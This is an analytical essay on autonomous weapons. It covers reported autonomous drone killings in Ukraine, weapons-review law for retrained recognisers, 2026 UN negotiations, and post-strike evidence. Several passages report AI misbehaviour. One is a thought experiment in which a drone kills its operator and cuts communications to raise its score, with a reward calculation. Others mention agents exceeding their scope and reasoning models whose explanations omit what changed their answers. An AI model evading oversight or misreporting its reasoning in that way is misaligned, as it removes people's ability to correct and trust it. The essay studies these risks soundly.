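Small Wars Journal argues that the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-decided" is collapsing. It has nearly collapsed for the operator who approves 95% of everything, but the other operator shows that this isn't inevitable. Two sets of advice after the Patriot deaths assumed that people could restore the difference. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that an army research team criticised "undisciplined automation" and recommended effective operator control and a reassessment of how much expertise crews needed. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator involvement, which it said would require changes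 to software, displays and training.

A spokesman for Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, however, told SpaceNews that the board's report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That may well be correct, but it offers little reassurance if the design allowed a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft while following the rules.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In the Patriot case a crew was present when the weapon fired, but in June 2026 *New Scientist* reported a Ukrainian test in which nobody could have intervened. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the report to 10 June and attributes the claim to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. He was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

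According to his account in Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. The drones flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes, then began to search a stretch of the front and attack whatever their recognition software found. The operators received no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

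Humans chose the area, the mode and the moment of launch, while software chose each target. Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He claimed to know the overall result in advance, although he could not have known whom the drones would find.

The evidence for this is weak. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* points out that Kokhanovskyy was not there, and no footage of the attack exists. The inspection is consistent with his account, but bodies and a wrecked truck on an active front do not prove which weapon hit them. He also had a commercial interest in presenting his industry's drones as effective. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) rightly presents the killings as a manufacturer's claim.

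Even if every detail is true, people chose to give up contact with the drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* stresses that people had deliberately switched the mode on, and that this was neither an accident nor "an AI gone rogue". None of these accounts mentions the drones learning during the flight, and they could have done everything described with models that did not change in flight.

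Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had never used the mode more widely, because its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. An officer from a drone regiment that had no part in the test told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator involved. But Kokhanovskyy said that the authorities were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule.

The evidence is even weaker for an earlier incident that may have been the first such attack. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish quadcopter, the Kargu-2, might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but according to Glavcom, nobody has confirmed that it killed anyone.

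### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. One drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *The New York Times* reported in August that software had guided the drone to its final target without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

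The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained Jetson Orin minicomputers, which the American company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision. Ukrainian officials said that the minicomputer from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack.

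The drone had no antenna, so nobody could steer it by radio, but it might have been flying to fixed coordinates. Its minicomputer could have run recognition software. The strongest evidence that the drone was meant to select a target is its code, but the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials' account of what the code contains. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs it received showed its module. The company does not sell the device in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that resellers offer it.

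Reporters from the *Times* photographed the modules of two other drones that had failed to explode. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Ukraine is a party to the war and has reasons to publicise a Russian atrocity, but it had described similar wreckage before the attack, so it is less likely to have invented the story for the occasion.

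According to the investigators, humans sent the drone to a particular gas station, where the software was supposed to choose the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* says that it clipped the wall of a residential building.

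As far as anyone has reported, the immediate cause of the three deaths was a collision, not a recogniser mistaking the people for something else. A piloted drone could also have crashed, though a pilot with a working link might have avoided the wall or steered away from the people near it. The loss of contact removed that chance, but the drone was still carrying out the attack that humans had planned.

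Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that the strike's operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is accurate but incomplete, because they had also selected the gas station. They knew where the attack would take place and what kind of object would attract the drone, whereas the Bakhmut account could be true even if its operators knew much less.

The software had learned from data what propane tanks look like before the attack. Nobody has reported that its parameters changed in flight. The drones were not transmitting, so they could not have used radio to share anything they learned. Russia could have retrained the software between attacks. Ukraine says tests in Zaporizhzhia had been going on since May, so there was time for several updates, but nobody has published evidence of one.

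Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. In November 2026, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* still stated that humans remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. This may be true of most of them. According to Meduza, drones in Ukraine until recently used machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator had already chosen. Applied to every weapon, the WGCU statement conflicts with the findings from Zaporizhzhia and provides no evidence against them.

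Anews notes more cautiously that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. More cases may follow. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known story of overreach by a weapon comes from a thought experiment. At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulation of a drone assigned to destroy missile sites. In his account, when the drone's human operator interfered, it killed the operator and cut the communications system. Many people, including reporters, believed the simulation had taken place. Hamilton soon explained that nobody had ever run it, although Undark's *The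 Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* notes that he still called the result a "plausible outcome".

Whether it is plausible depends on what the drone can do and what earns it points. Suppose that it receives one point for each missile site it destroys. There are ten sites, and the operator forbids four of the attacks:

score if the drone obeys = 10 − 4 = 6

score if nobody can forbid an attack = 10

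A system that only tried to raise this score would gain four points by getting rid of the operator. The designers might subtract 20 points for harming the operator, which would reduce that score to −10. But unless they also penalized destroying the radio mast, the drone could still score 10 by doing that. They could also give the drone a point for every attack it calls off when told to. Obeying would then score 6 + 4 = 10, so the drone would gain nothing by cutting off the operator. Two points per cancelled attack would be too many, because the drone could then raise its score by proposing attacks that the operator was certain to forbid.

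This calculation matters only for software that chooses between actions that include attacking the operator or the mast, and that has found, through training or planning, that such an attack raises its score for the whole mission. A recogniser that labels a vehicle a "launcher" does neither, even if the label is wrong. Nothing in the accounts of Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia suggests that those drones could do so.

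In 2026, AI agents from civilian laboratories acted beyond their authorised scope, so overreach by capable software is a documented problem. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) mentions scheming agents and AI-guided drones together in a call for humans to act. The connection is reasonable if armies intend to give similar agents control of weapons. But the incidents are poor evidence about the drones in Ukraine, because an agent that can run programs and try one approach after another has many more ways to exceed its task than a drone that can only fly, recognise objects and explode.

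### How far fixed limits help

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can fully predict what learning systems will do, and that jamming makes human control an illusion. On this view, more capable weapons will be harder to stop because they will have more options and depend less on people to keep operating.

The reply is that a weapon with limits it cannot change differs from an open-ended agent. A drone with one warhead can explode only once, and its battery limits how far it can fly. Humans can control such a weapon before launch by choosing where, when and against what to send it, much as an artillery crew does with a shell it cannot call back. Losing contact is then less serious, because the limits still apply.

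How well this works depends on what enforces each limit:

| Limit | What enforces it | Can retraining the recogniser weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | The single warhead | No |
| Flight time | The battery or a timer | No |
| Area | Navigation software | No, but jamming or a poor map can |
| Type of target | The recogniser | Yes |

The physical limits are the most dependable. Ten single-use drones can cause at most ten explosions, whatever their software does. An area limit is weaker because the drone has to determine its own location, and the drones in Zaporizhzhia seem to have relied on stored terrain images to do so. The limit on targets is the least secure for a learning weapon, because the part that learns also enforces the limit. A drone ordered to attack only launchers can attack anything its current parameters classify as a launcher.

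Physical limits also allow a great deal of harm, because they can keep a weapon within a district without protecting the people who live there. The Zaporizhzhia drone presumably exploded no more than once and came down near the place its operators had chosen, yet three civilians died.

The record so far supports the reply to the claim that weapons have already escaped human control. Castellanos-Jankiewicz bases his warning partly on the ability of machine-learning systems to "adapt in real time", but neither of his two cases is known to have involved such adaptation. Greater capability could have prevented some of the harm. A drone that flew better might have avoided the building in Zaporizhzhia, and a Patriot with tighter criteria might not have shot down the Tornado.

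His argument becomes stronger if armies use greater capability as a reason to loosen the limits. An order to attack a launcher in a given square kilometre within the next ten minutes leaves the software little to decide, while an order to stop the enemy from supplying his launchers leaves it to decide what counts as supply, where to look and when to stop. A weapon that could return, rearm and fly again would also no longer be limited to a single warhead. Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to move in this direction, as do the talks about relaxing the Ukrainian rule.

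The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said a Russian group had used its model Claude to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones, and that the company had disrupted the work. Human control depends partly on whether such a model only helps write a drone's software or also makes decisions on board during an attack. Fixed software can still have narrow limits when an AI wrote it, but an agent that plans its own mission needs limits that its planning cannot get around.

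In the hypothetical truck case, the drone formally complied with every limit. It stayed in its sector, attacked once and kept to its threshold. But after the overnight retraining, the commander's restriction to rocket launchers may have allowed an attack on a farm truck that the previous version of the software would have left alone.

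## What must be checked when a weapon changes after approval?

In the hypothetical truck case, a lawyer reviewed the drone before it entered service and found it lawful. The contractor later retrained the recogniser overnight, so the lawyer knew nothing about the version that attacked the farm truck. Whether the old approval still covered the drone depends on what a weapons review approves.

### How a weapons review works

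A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops or buys a weapon, so a lawyer can object long before delivery.

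The treaty does not prescribe a procedure, but a reviewer has to answer roughly these questions:

1. Does a specific rule ban the weapon, as with chemical weapons or lasers designed to blind people?
2. Is the weapon of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
3. Is it indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires?
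4. If it passes, what conditions should the army place on its use?

The third question is usually the hardest for a weapon with a recogniser. According to the ICRC, the answer depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor picks up the necessary information, whether the software is reliable, and whether the strike hits what the software selected. A lawyer cannot work these things out from the treaty. In the truck case, the lawyer needed figures from testers, such as how often the recogniser mistook trucks for launchers in farmland.

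The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so the lawyer must know where the army intends to send the weapon but does not have to consider every possible misuse. If the army told the lawyer that the drone would hunt launchers in empty desert, the approval is little evidence that the drone can lawfully be used in a farming district, even if nobody has changed the software.

No international body checks these reviews, and states rarely publish them. Some important military powers, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol. The ICRC considers reviews critical for every state, because an army has to know whether it can lawfully use the weapons it buys.

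For most weapons, an approval can last for years because the weapon's behavior changes little. A shell, for example, will behave next year much as it did in the tests. If engineers fit a larger warhead, people can see the change and ask the lawyer to review the weapon again. Retraining a drone changes its parameters but not its appearance, so people may not notice that the test results in the lawyer's file apply only to the old parameters.

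### Which updates need a new review?

The strictest rule would require a legal review of every change. Nobody would have to judge whether an update was important, but even a correction to the battery display would need a review. A contractor who retrained the recogniser every night would cause 365 reviews a year. The lawyers would probably start approving updates without reading them closely, or the army would stop correcting known errors to avoid the paperwork, even though an old recogniser with a known fault can be more dangerous than a new one.

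The ICRC proposes a narrower test, under which states must conduct a new review if a modification changes a weapon's function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes machine learning that affects how it selects or engages targets. The change to the battery display would not require a new review, but the overnight retraining in the truck case would, because the recogniser selected the targets. The old approval therefore did not cover the new version under this test. But almost any retraining shifts some scores, so for recognisers the ICRC's test is nearly as demanding as a rule that covers every update.

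The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, sets a higher threshold for review. It asks for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement, or on the weapon's anticipated effects. Under this threshold, lawyers wouldn't have to review trivial updates. But somebody has to test an update to know whether its impact is significant, and the answer depends on what they measure.

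Take the sector with 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks again. Suppose that the recogniser finds 95% of the launchers both before and after an update, while its false-alarm rate for trucks rises from 1% to 2%:

overall accuracy: from 99.0% to 98.0%

false alarms: from 10 to 20

An engineer could fairly call this a drop of one percentage point, even though a farmer could say the risk has doubled. Both error rates can also stay the same while the errors themselves change. For example, the new version might stop mistaking ten particular trucks for launchers but start mistaking ten others, and any warning the commander had received about the old errors would then be out of date.

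Small changes can also add up. If a certain farm truck starts with a launcher score of 0.72 and nightly retraining raises it by 0.02, the score reaches 0.92 after ten nights and passes the threshold of 0.9, although no single update looks significant. The contractor would therefore have to compare each new version with the one the lawyer approved, not with the previous night's.

The lawyer could also approve limits in advance, stating the types of target, the kinds of terrain, and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for each type of civilian vehicle. A new version that passed tests of all these limits could fly without another legal review, and any other version would go back to the lawyer. This seems the most practical arrangement for an army at war, since a computer can run much of the test overnight. But it protects people only from errors that somebody thought to test for. In the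 truck case, the test would have helped if it had included farm trucks seen from a low angle, but otherwise the new version might have passed.

All of these tests also require honest reporting from the contractor, who may be the only party that knows an update has happened. An army that wants its lawyers to review updates must first require the contractor to report them.

### Learning after activation

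When a weapon is updated between missions, someone could check the new version before take-off. There is no such chance when a weapon learns in the field, and the ICRC argues that weapons that change this way may be unlawful altogether.

The ICRC's argument starts from the ban on indiscriminate weapons. To direct a weapon at a military objective, users must be able to anticipate what will make it strike. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack, because that is the last point at which a human can assess the strike. The user must therefore judge at activation whether every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. If learning then changes what triggers the weapon, that judgement no longer matches how the weapon behaves. The ICRC compares using a system whose output nobody can understand,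 predict or explain to "blind firing", and concludes that a weapon of this kind is likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

A weapon that is indiscriminate by nature fails the review, so the army may not use it at all. A finding that a particular attack was unlawful is narrower, because an army that attacks indiscriminately with an ordinary gun can still use the same gun lawfully the next day.

The argument is convincing for a loitering munition that changes what it classifies as a launcher in flight, but weaker for learning that does not affect which targets are attacked. A drone might learn during a flight to compensate for a damaged propeller. This changes how it functions but not what it attacks, and may even make it more accurate. The ICRC would probably accept this distinction, because its own test for new reviews concentrates on selection and engagement.

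The argument about learning after activation does not apply to the drone in the truck case, because its parameters stayed the same throughout the flight. The ICRC's concern about opacity might apply. The ICRC says a review requires an autonomous weapon to be understandable, predictable and explainable. A strict reading would exclude most modern recognisers, because nobody can fully explain why they gave a particular picture a particular score. But the ICRC's proposed treaty ban covers weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, and leaves open what counts as sufficient.

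Kwik and Van Engers, who distinguish foreseeability from explainability, argue more conditionally that IHL contains no rule against opaque software as such, but that opacity becomes a legal problem when it prevents people from doing something the law requires. They look for this problem during development, before deployment and after it. A reviewer who cannot foresee how a weapon will behave cannot determine whether its normal use would be lawful. A commander with the same problem cannot judge whether an attack would distinguish between soldiers and civilians or cause excessive civilian harm. After the attack, a lack of explanation makes it harder to establish what went wrong. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using fully opaque AI could violate international law, and they urge states to build in interpretability even though this may reduce performance somewhat.

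In the truck case, the recogniser had always been opaque, but test results had compensated for that. The army had no such results for the retrained version.

### The case for existing law

Several governments doubt that learning weapons need new rules. At a United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, because IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It also said that such weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide on the form of human control.

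Singapore gave a more detailed defence at the expert group's session that began on 31 August. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, Singapore's delegate argued that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". Under that standard, reviewers assess what a weapon will do in its normal, intended or expected use. Singapore also objected to a proposal that humans should be able to put their judgment into effect throughout a system's operation, citing air defence, where people may have only seconds to respond.

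On this view, tight limits can make up for a lot of unpredictability. Suppose a commander sends the drone for ten minutes into a square kilometre of desert where reconnaissance has found no civilians. If the recogniser mistakes a rock for a launcher, the army loses a drone but nobody dies. The lawyer doesn't need to know every error the recogniser could make, only that none is likely to hurt a civilian there. An update also matters less, because the new version can do no more harm in an empty desert than the old one.

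The ICRC accepts part of this. It says that a rigorous review under existing law should produce many of the limits it wants, including those on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes. It also told the expert group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself.

They disagree about whether states will impose such limits without a treaty. Armies rarely fight in places without civilians, and the commander in the truck case wanted to stop launchers that were firing from farmland. The ICRC notes that states already disagree about which limits follow from existing law. If each state also chooses its own form of control, as Russia proposes, one government's lawyers may reject a drone that another's approve, and no outside body will compare their reasoning. Existing law may be sufficient in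 principle if lawyers apply it strictly, so a treaty would mainly help where they do not or where governments do not consult them.

### What national rules require

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system whose operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, must be tested and evaluated again to check that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. Under the directive, an approved autonomous weapon must also go back to senior officials if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those they approved.

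The directive is unusually explicit about learning, and its most natural reading would require new tests after the overnight retraining in the truck case. But those tests would not replace a new legal review, because even if they established that the false-alarm rate for trucks had doubled, a lawyer would still have to decide whether the weapon was lawful in farmland. The directive also does not specify how many tests are enough, and one night is far too short for the number of flights the earlier calculation required.

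As a member of the protocol, the United Kingdom must conduct Article 36 reviews. Its Ministry of Defence also issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This directive covers military AI in general, including systems that are not weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for their organisations' compliance. It applies from planning until a system leaves service, which suits software that keeps changing because the requirements continue after the first approval.

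British diplomats made a similar argument at the expert group, warning that concentrating on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life would miss other important kinds of control. That is true of updates, but an officer who is responsible for drones throughout their life also needs a clear rule for when to ground them.

By contrast, Türkiye, which is not a member of the protocol, said in a statement in the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026 that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It did not accept that the expert group's wording reflected settled law for every state. It also said that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Governments understandably want to protect such material, but an importing state that cannot see the training data will find it harder to review what it has bought. If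 the foreign manufacturer also supplies the updates, the importer may have to rely entirely on its own tests.

### From "significantly" to "material"

The expert group whose definition of autonomous weapons appeared earlier also tried to write rules for weapons that change. Its December 2025 draft would have had states ensure that no weapon could "significantly" change its own mission parameters (instructions such as the area, duration and type of target), for instance by learning in real time, unless a human intervened.

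*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers from other states and organisations objected to the word "significantly" at an online meeting with the group's chair in January. A few also pointed out that AI systems receive continuous updates, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications.

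Some qualification is reasonable, because without one a drone that changed its route to avoid a storm might break the rule. But "significantly" is hard to apply when a system learns in the field. If the radio link fails, no human can judge whether a change is significant, so the designers would have to build that judgment into the same system that is changing. A fixed list of things the system may change, such as its route and speed, would be easier to check.

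The clause also has a gap that removing the word would not close. A recogniser could learn in flight to classify farm trucks as launchers while the instruction "attack only launchers" stayed the same. Whether its mission parameters had changed would depend on whether "launcher" means the label or the objects given that label. The clause covers only changes made by the system itself, so it would not apply to the truck case, in which humans retrained the recogniser between missions. That case falls under the provision on reviewing modifications, which in December said only that states "should" carry out such reviews.

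Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, also objected to this. It told the group in March that weapons reviews were already a legal obligation under Article 36, and it wanted the whole section to become the basis for binding rules.

The text had changed several times by the final session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September, the day before the group adopted the final version. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, says the draft contains assurances that only a human can change the system's "target and mission parameters". The mention of targets would help close the gap if it covers what the recogniser treats as a target.

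According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said two days later that his revised draft now used the term "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not set a numerical threshold either, but lawyers often call a fact material if it could affect a decision. On that reading, a change would be material if it could alter the user's judgment that an attack was lawful. This is a better test than the size of the change, since a small shift in the parameters can have fatal results.

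Delegates negotiated until the last evening, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair's explanation of 3 September is therefore good evidence of what he proposed, but weaker evidence of the exact words the group adopted. Türkiye's statement, made shortly before adoption, shows that the text still had a paragraph on mission parameters. Türkiye understood it to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. It also listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must", which is stronger than December's "should". But it read "must" as restating each state's existing duties, so the stronger verb may change very little for a state outside the protocol.

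### How much control the text asks for

Participants in the final session also argued over the phrase "human judgement and control", which the chair proposed changing to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the new order because the old phrase could suggest that humans must continuously control a weapon. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both control and judgment.

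For a learning weapon, the dispute over word order has practical consequences. If judgment at the design stage counts, it must still apply to the weapon after every update. In the truck case, the engineers who chose the first training pictures had exercised judgment about a version that the drone was no longer running.

States also disagreed about whether the specific measures were compulsory. These included limits on targets, time and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Canada said it did not regard them as existing obligations or as requirements that all applied together. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, even if the details varied, and said they already described ordinary military practice. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make essential safeguards optional.

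Some earlier provisions were dropped. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) regrets the loss of one that restricted targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. These stay military wherever they are, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The restriction would reduce the danger that a target's status changes after launch. It would not have saved the farm truck, because the order already named only rocket launchers, which are military by nature, and the recogniser misidentified the truck.

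The ICRC also praised a requirement in the July draft that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair's September revision kept a provision on understanding, but he said the text would ensure only that the system *can* be understood, because actual understanding was difficult to ensure. This is a weaker demand, since a long manual may make a weapon understandable in principle to a crew that has had no time to read it since the last update.

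On the final day, the chair clarified that the group's description of an autonomous weapon distinguishes between a category of targets, within which the system picks the objects to attack, and a specific group that humans have chosen, such as a particular formation. A drone that hunts any launcher in a sector falls under the description. If the commander had instead chosen three particular launchers from a satellite image, the drone might fall outside it. But the recogniser would still have to find those three, and an update could lead it to the wrong vehicle.

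### The mandate of November 2026

The group's report contained no binding rules. It recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Any of the convention's more than 120 member states could therefore block a stronger outcome.

The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews, its decision gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Accounts of the decision's wording differ slightly. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the conference's Swiss president both spoke of "elaborating" an instrument, while Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected "negotiate" and that participants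 settled on "develop". Under either wording, the member states have not agreed that the instrument will bind them.

Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. Russia said in September that it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, which supports this account. Türkiye had also said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Austria wanted the work to lead to one and argued that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

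Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution from October in which 163 states had asked for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. That majority could not decide the matter in Geneva, where the convention works by consensus.

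## Why is it hard to establish what happened after a strike?

The July draft that the ICRC praised would have required autonomous weapons to be traceable. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* defines traceability as the ability to use a system's logs, the origin of its data and the steps of its decision to reconstruct how it reached a particular output. After a strike, investigators need such records from the weapon, the people who sent it and the company that trained it, and each set can be missing for a different reason.

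### The evidence

| Evidence | What it can settle | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | What was in front of the camera | The explosion destroys the recorder, and jamming stops the video |
| Model version | How the software scored the object | The next update overwrites it |
| Training data | Why this version differs from the last | The contractor deletes it or calls it a trade secret |
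| Thresholds | Why that score led to an attack | A technician changes them without a note |
| Human commands | Who ordered what, and when | The crew gives orders by voice, or the army classifies the log |
| Communications | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack | A dead link looks the same whether it was jammed, broken or switched off |
| Reasons for approval | What the reviewer and the commander knew | Nobody writes them down, or the state keeps them secret |

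Lack of storage is a poor reason for failing to keep each version of a model. A recogniser with 50 million parameters of four bytes each takes 200 megabytes, so a contractor who retrained it every night could keep a year's versions in 73 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Saving ten minutes of video from each flight, at five megabits per second, would add 375 megabytes per flight.

Video of a strike can be hard to recover. If a drone explodes on its target while its link is jammed, the last few seconds of video exist only on the drone. A recorder built to survive the explosion would add weight, and the enemy might find it first. Much of what is publicly known about the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone comes from an unencrypted computer that Ukrainians obtained. An army that wants to prevent such disclosures will encrypt or erase its drones' memory, which also keeps the evidence from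 outside investigators.

Governments also withhold records that survive. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes one such decision in the United States, and CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a proposal that could keep many more defence records from the public. A military investigator with clearance could presumably still read the files, but families and journalists would have less chance of learning why the army considered a weapon fit for use.

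### The truck case with and without records

Suppose that in the invented truck case the army and the contractor kept everything. Investigators recover the picture the drone acted on and run it through a saved copy of the retrained recogniser. The launcher score is 0.93, as in the drone's log. They then run the picture through the version the lawyer had reviewed and get 0.58. The threshold was 0.9 throughout, so the old version would not have attacked based on this picture.

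Next, the investigators look for the cause in the training data. The new footage contained 400 clips of launchers filmed from a low angle, but only six of farm trucks. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the pictures, so a single repetition would prove little. They therefore repeat the overnight retraining 20 times with the original footage and 20 times with more farm trucks added. Of the 20 versions trained on the original footage, 17 score the truck above 0.9, compared with only two of the 20 trained with the added trucks. This is good evidence that the shortage of truck footage caused the mistake.

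The contractor's messages show that at one in the morning the programmer asked for more footage of civilian vehicles, and a manager answered that there was no time. No amount of retraining could reveal that exchange.

Suppose that the explosion destroyed the recorder and that the following night's update overwrote the recogniser. The investigators have a wrecked truck, the mission order, the villagers' accounts and the operator's memory of the video before the link failed. This evidence fits four explanations, and each would lead them to examine a different party. They would look at the contractor if the retraining caused the error, and at the reviewing lawyer if the version he or she approved would have made it too. They would look at the commander if a real launcher had driven away moments earlier, and at the enemy if it had planted misleading scenes in the footage.

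If the training footage survived, the contractor could still repeat the retraining. Seventeen errors in 20 attempts would show that a version trained this way was likely to mistake the truck for a launcher, but would not prove that the lost version did.

### What a replay can prove

Investigators can replay a saved model to establish what that version does with a particular input. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the version or the threshold, and see whether the result changes. They can't do this with a soldier, who can't make the same decision again without knowing how it ended.

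The replay has to include everything that affected the score, even the program that cropped and resized the picture. Different computer chips may round long sums differently, which hardly matters for a score of 0.93 but could push a score of 0.8999 over the threshold. Investigators also need to know that the files are genuine. If the contractor computes a digital fingerprint of each version (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and gives it to the army before take-off, nobody can later substitute a version that performs better without being noticed.

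Even a perfect replay can't answer every question about the invented case. The old version would have flown on and taken other pictures of the truck, perhaps from a worse angle, and those pictures don't exist to be replayed. A replay also can't show whether the commander should have kept the drone away from farmland.

Language models, which generate text and are now part of some targeting software, are harder to replay because their output is usually partly random. The same question can produce different recommendations. Investigators therefore need the original output as well as the model. They also have to run the model many times to find out whether that output was typical.

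### What explanation methods can show

A replay gives the score but doesn't show what in the picture produced it. Heat maps are a common way to explain a result. They colour the parts of the picture that supposedly influenced it most, but some are misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested several heat map methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones. This erases everything the network learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Some methods still produced much the same map, because they mostly traced the edges of objects.

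Investigators can also cover part of the picture and run the recogniser on it again. If hiding the irrigation pipes on the farm truck reduces the launcher score from 0.93 to 0.35, while hiding the field behind it leaves the score at 0.90, the pipes probably mattered. But part of the drop may occur because a truck with a grey rectangle on its back is an unfamiliar picture. The test cannot show why the recogniser associated pipes with launchers, or whether anyone should have noticed.

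A language model can explain its answers in sentences, but those explanations are not necessarily accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, the reasoning did so in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Explanations that left out the hint were also longer on average, so a detailed explanation can still omit what changed the answer.

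The tests gave exam questions to models from early 2025, so the percentages do not apply directly to targeting software. But they show that a model's fluent account of a decision can leave out something that changed it. Investigators should treat such an account as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input.

### When a human signs

When a decision-support system recommends a target, investigators can question the officer who approved it, but the officer may be unable to say why the target was chosen. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target is "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". The officer can check the target against other evidence, but this takes time, and an officer who skips the check can give no reason for the approval beyond the recommendation.

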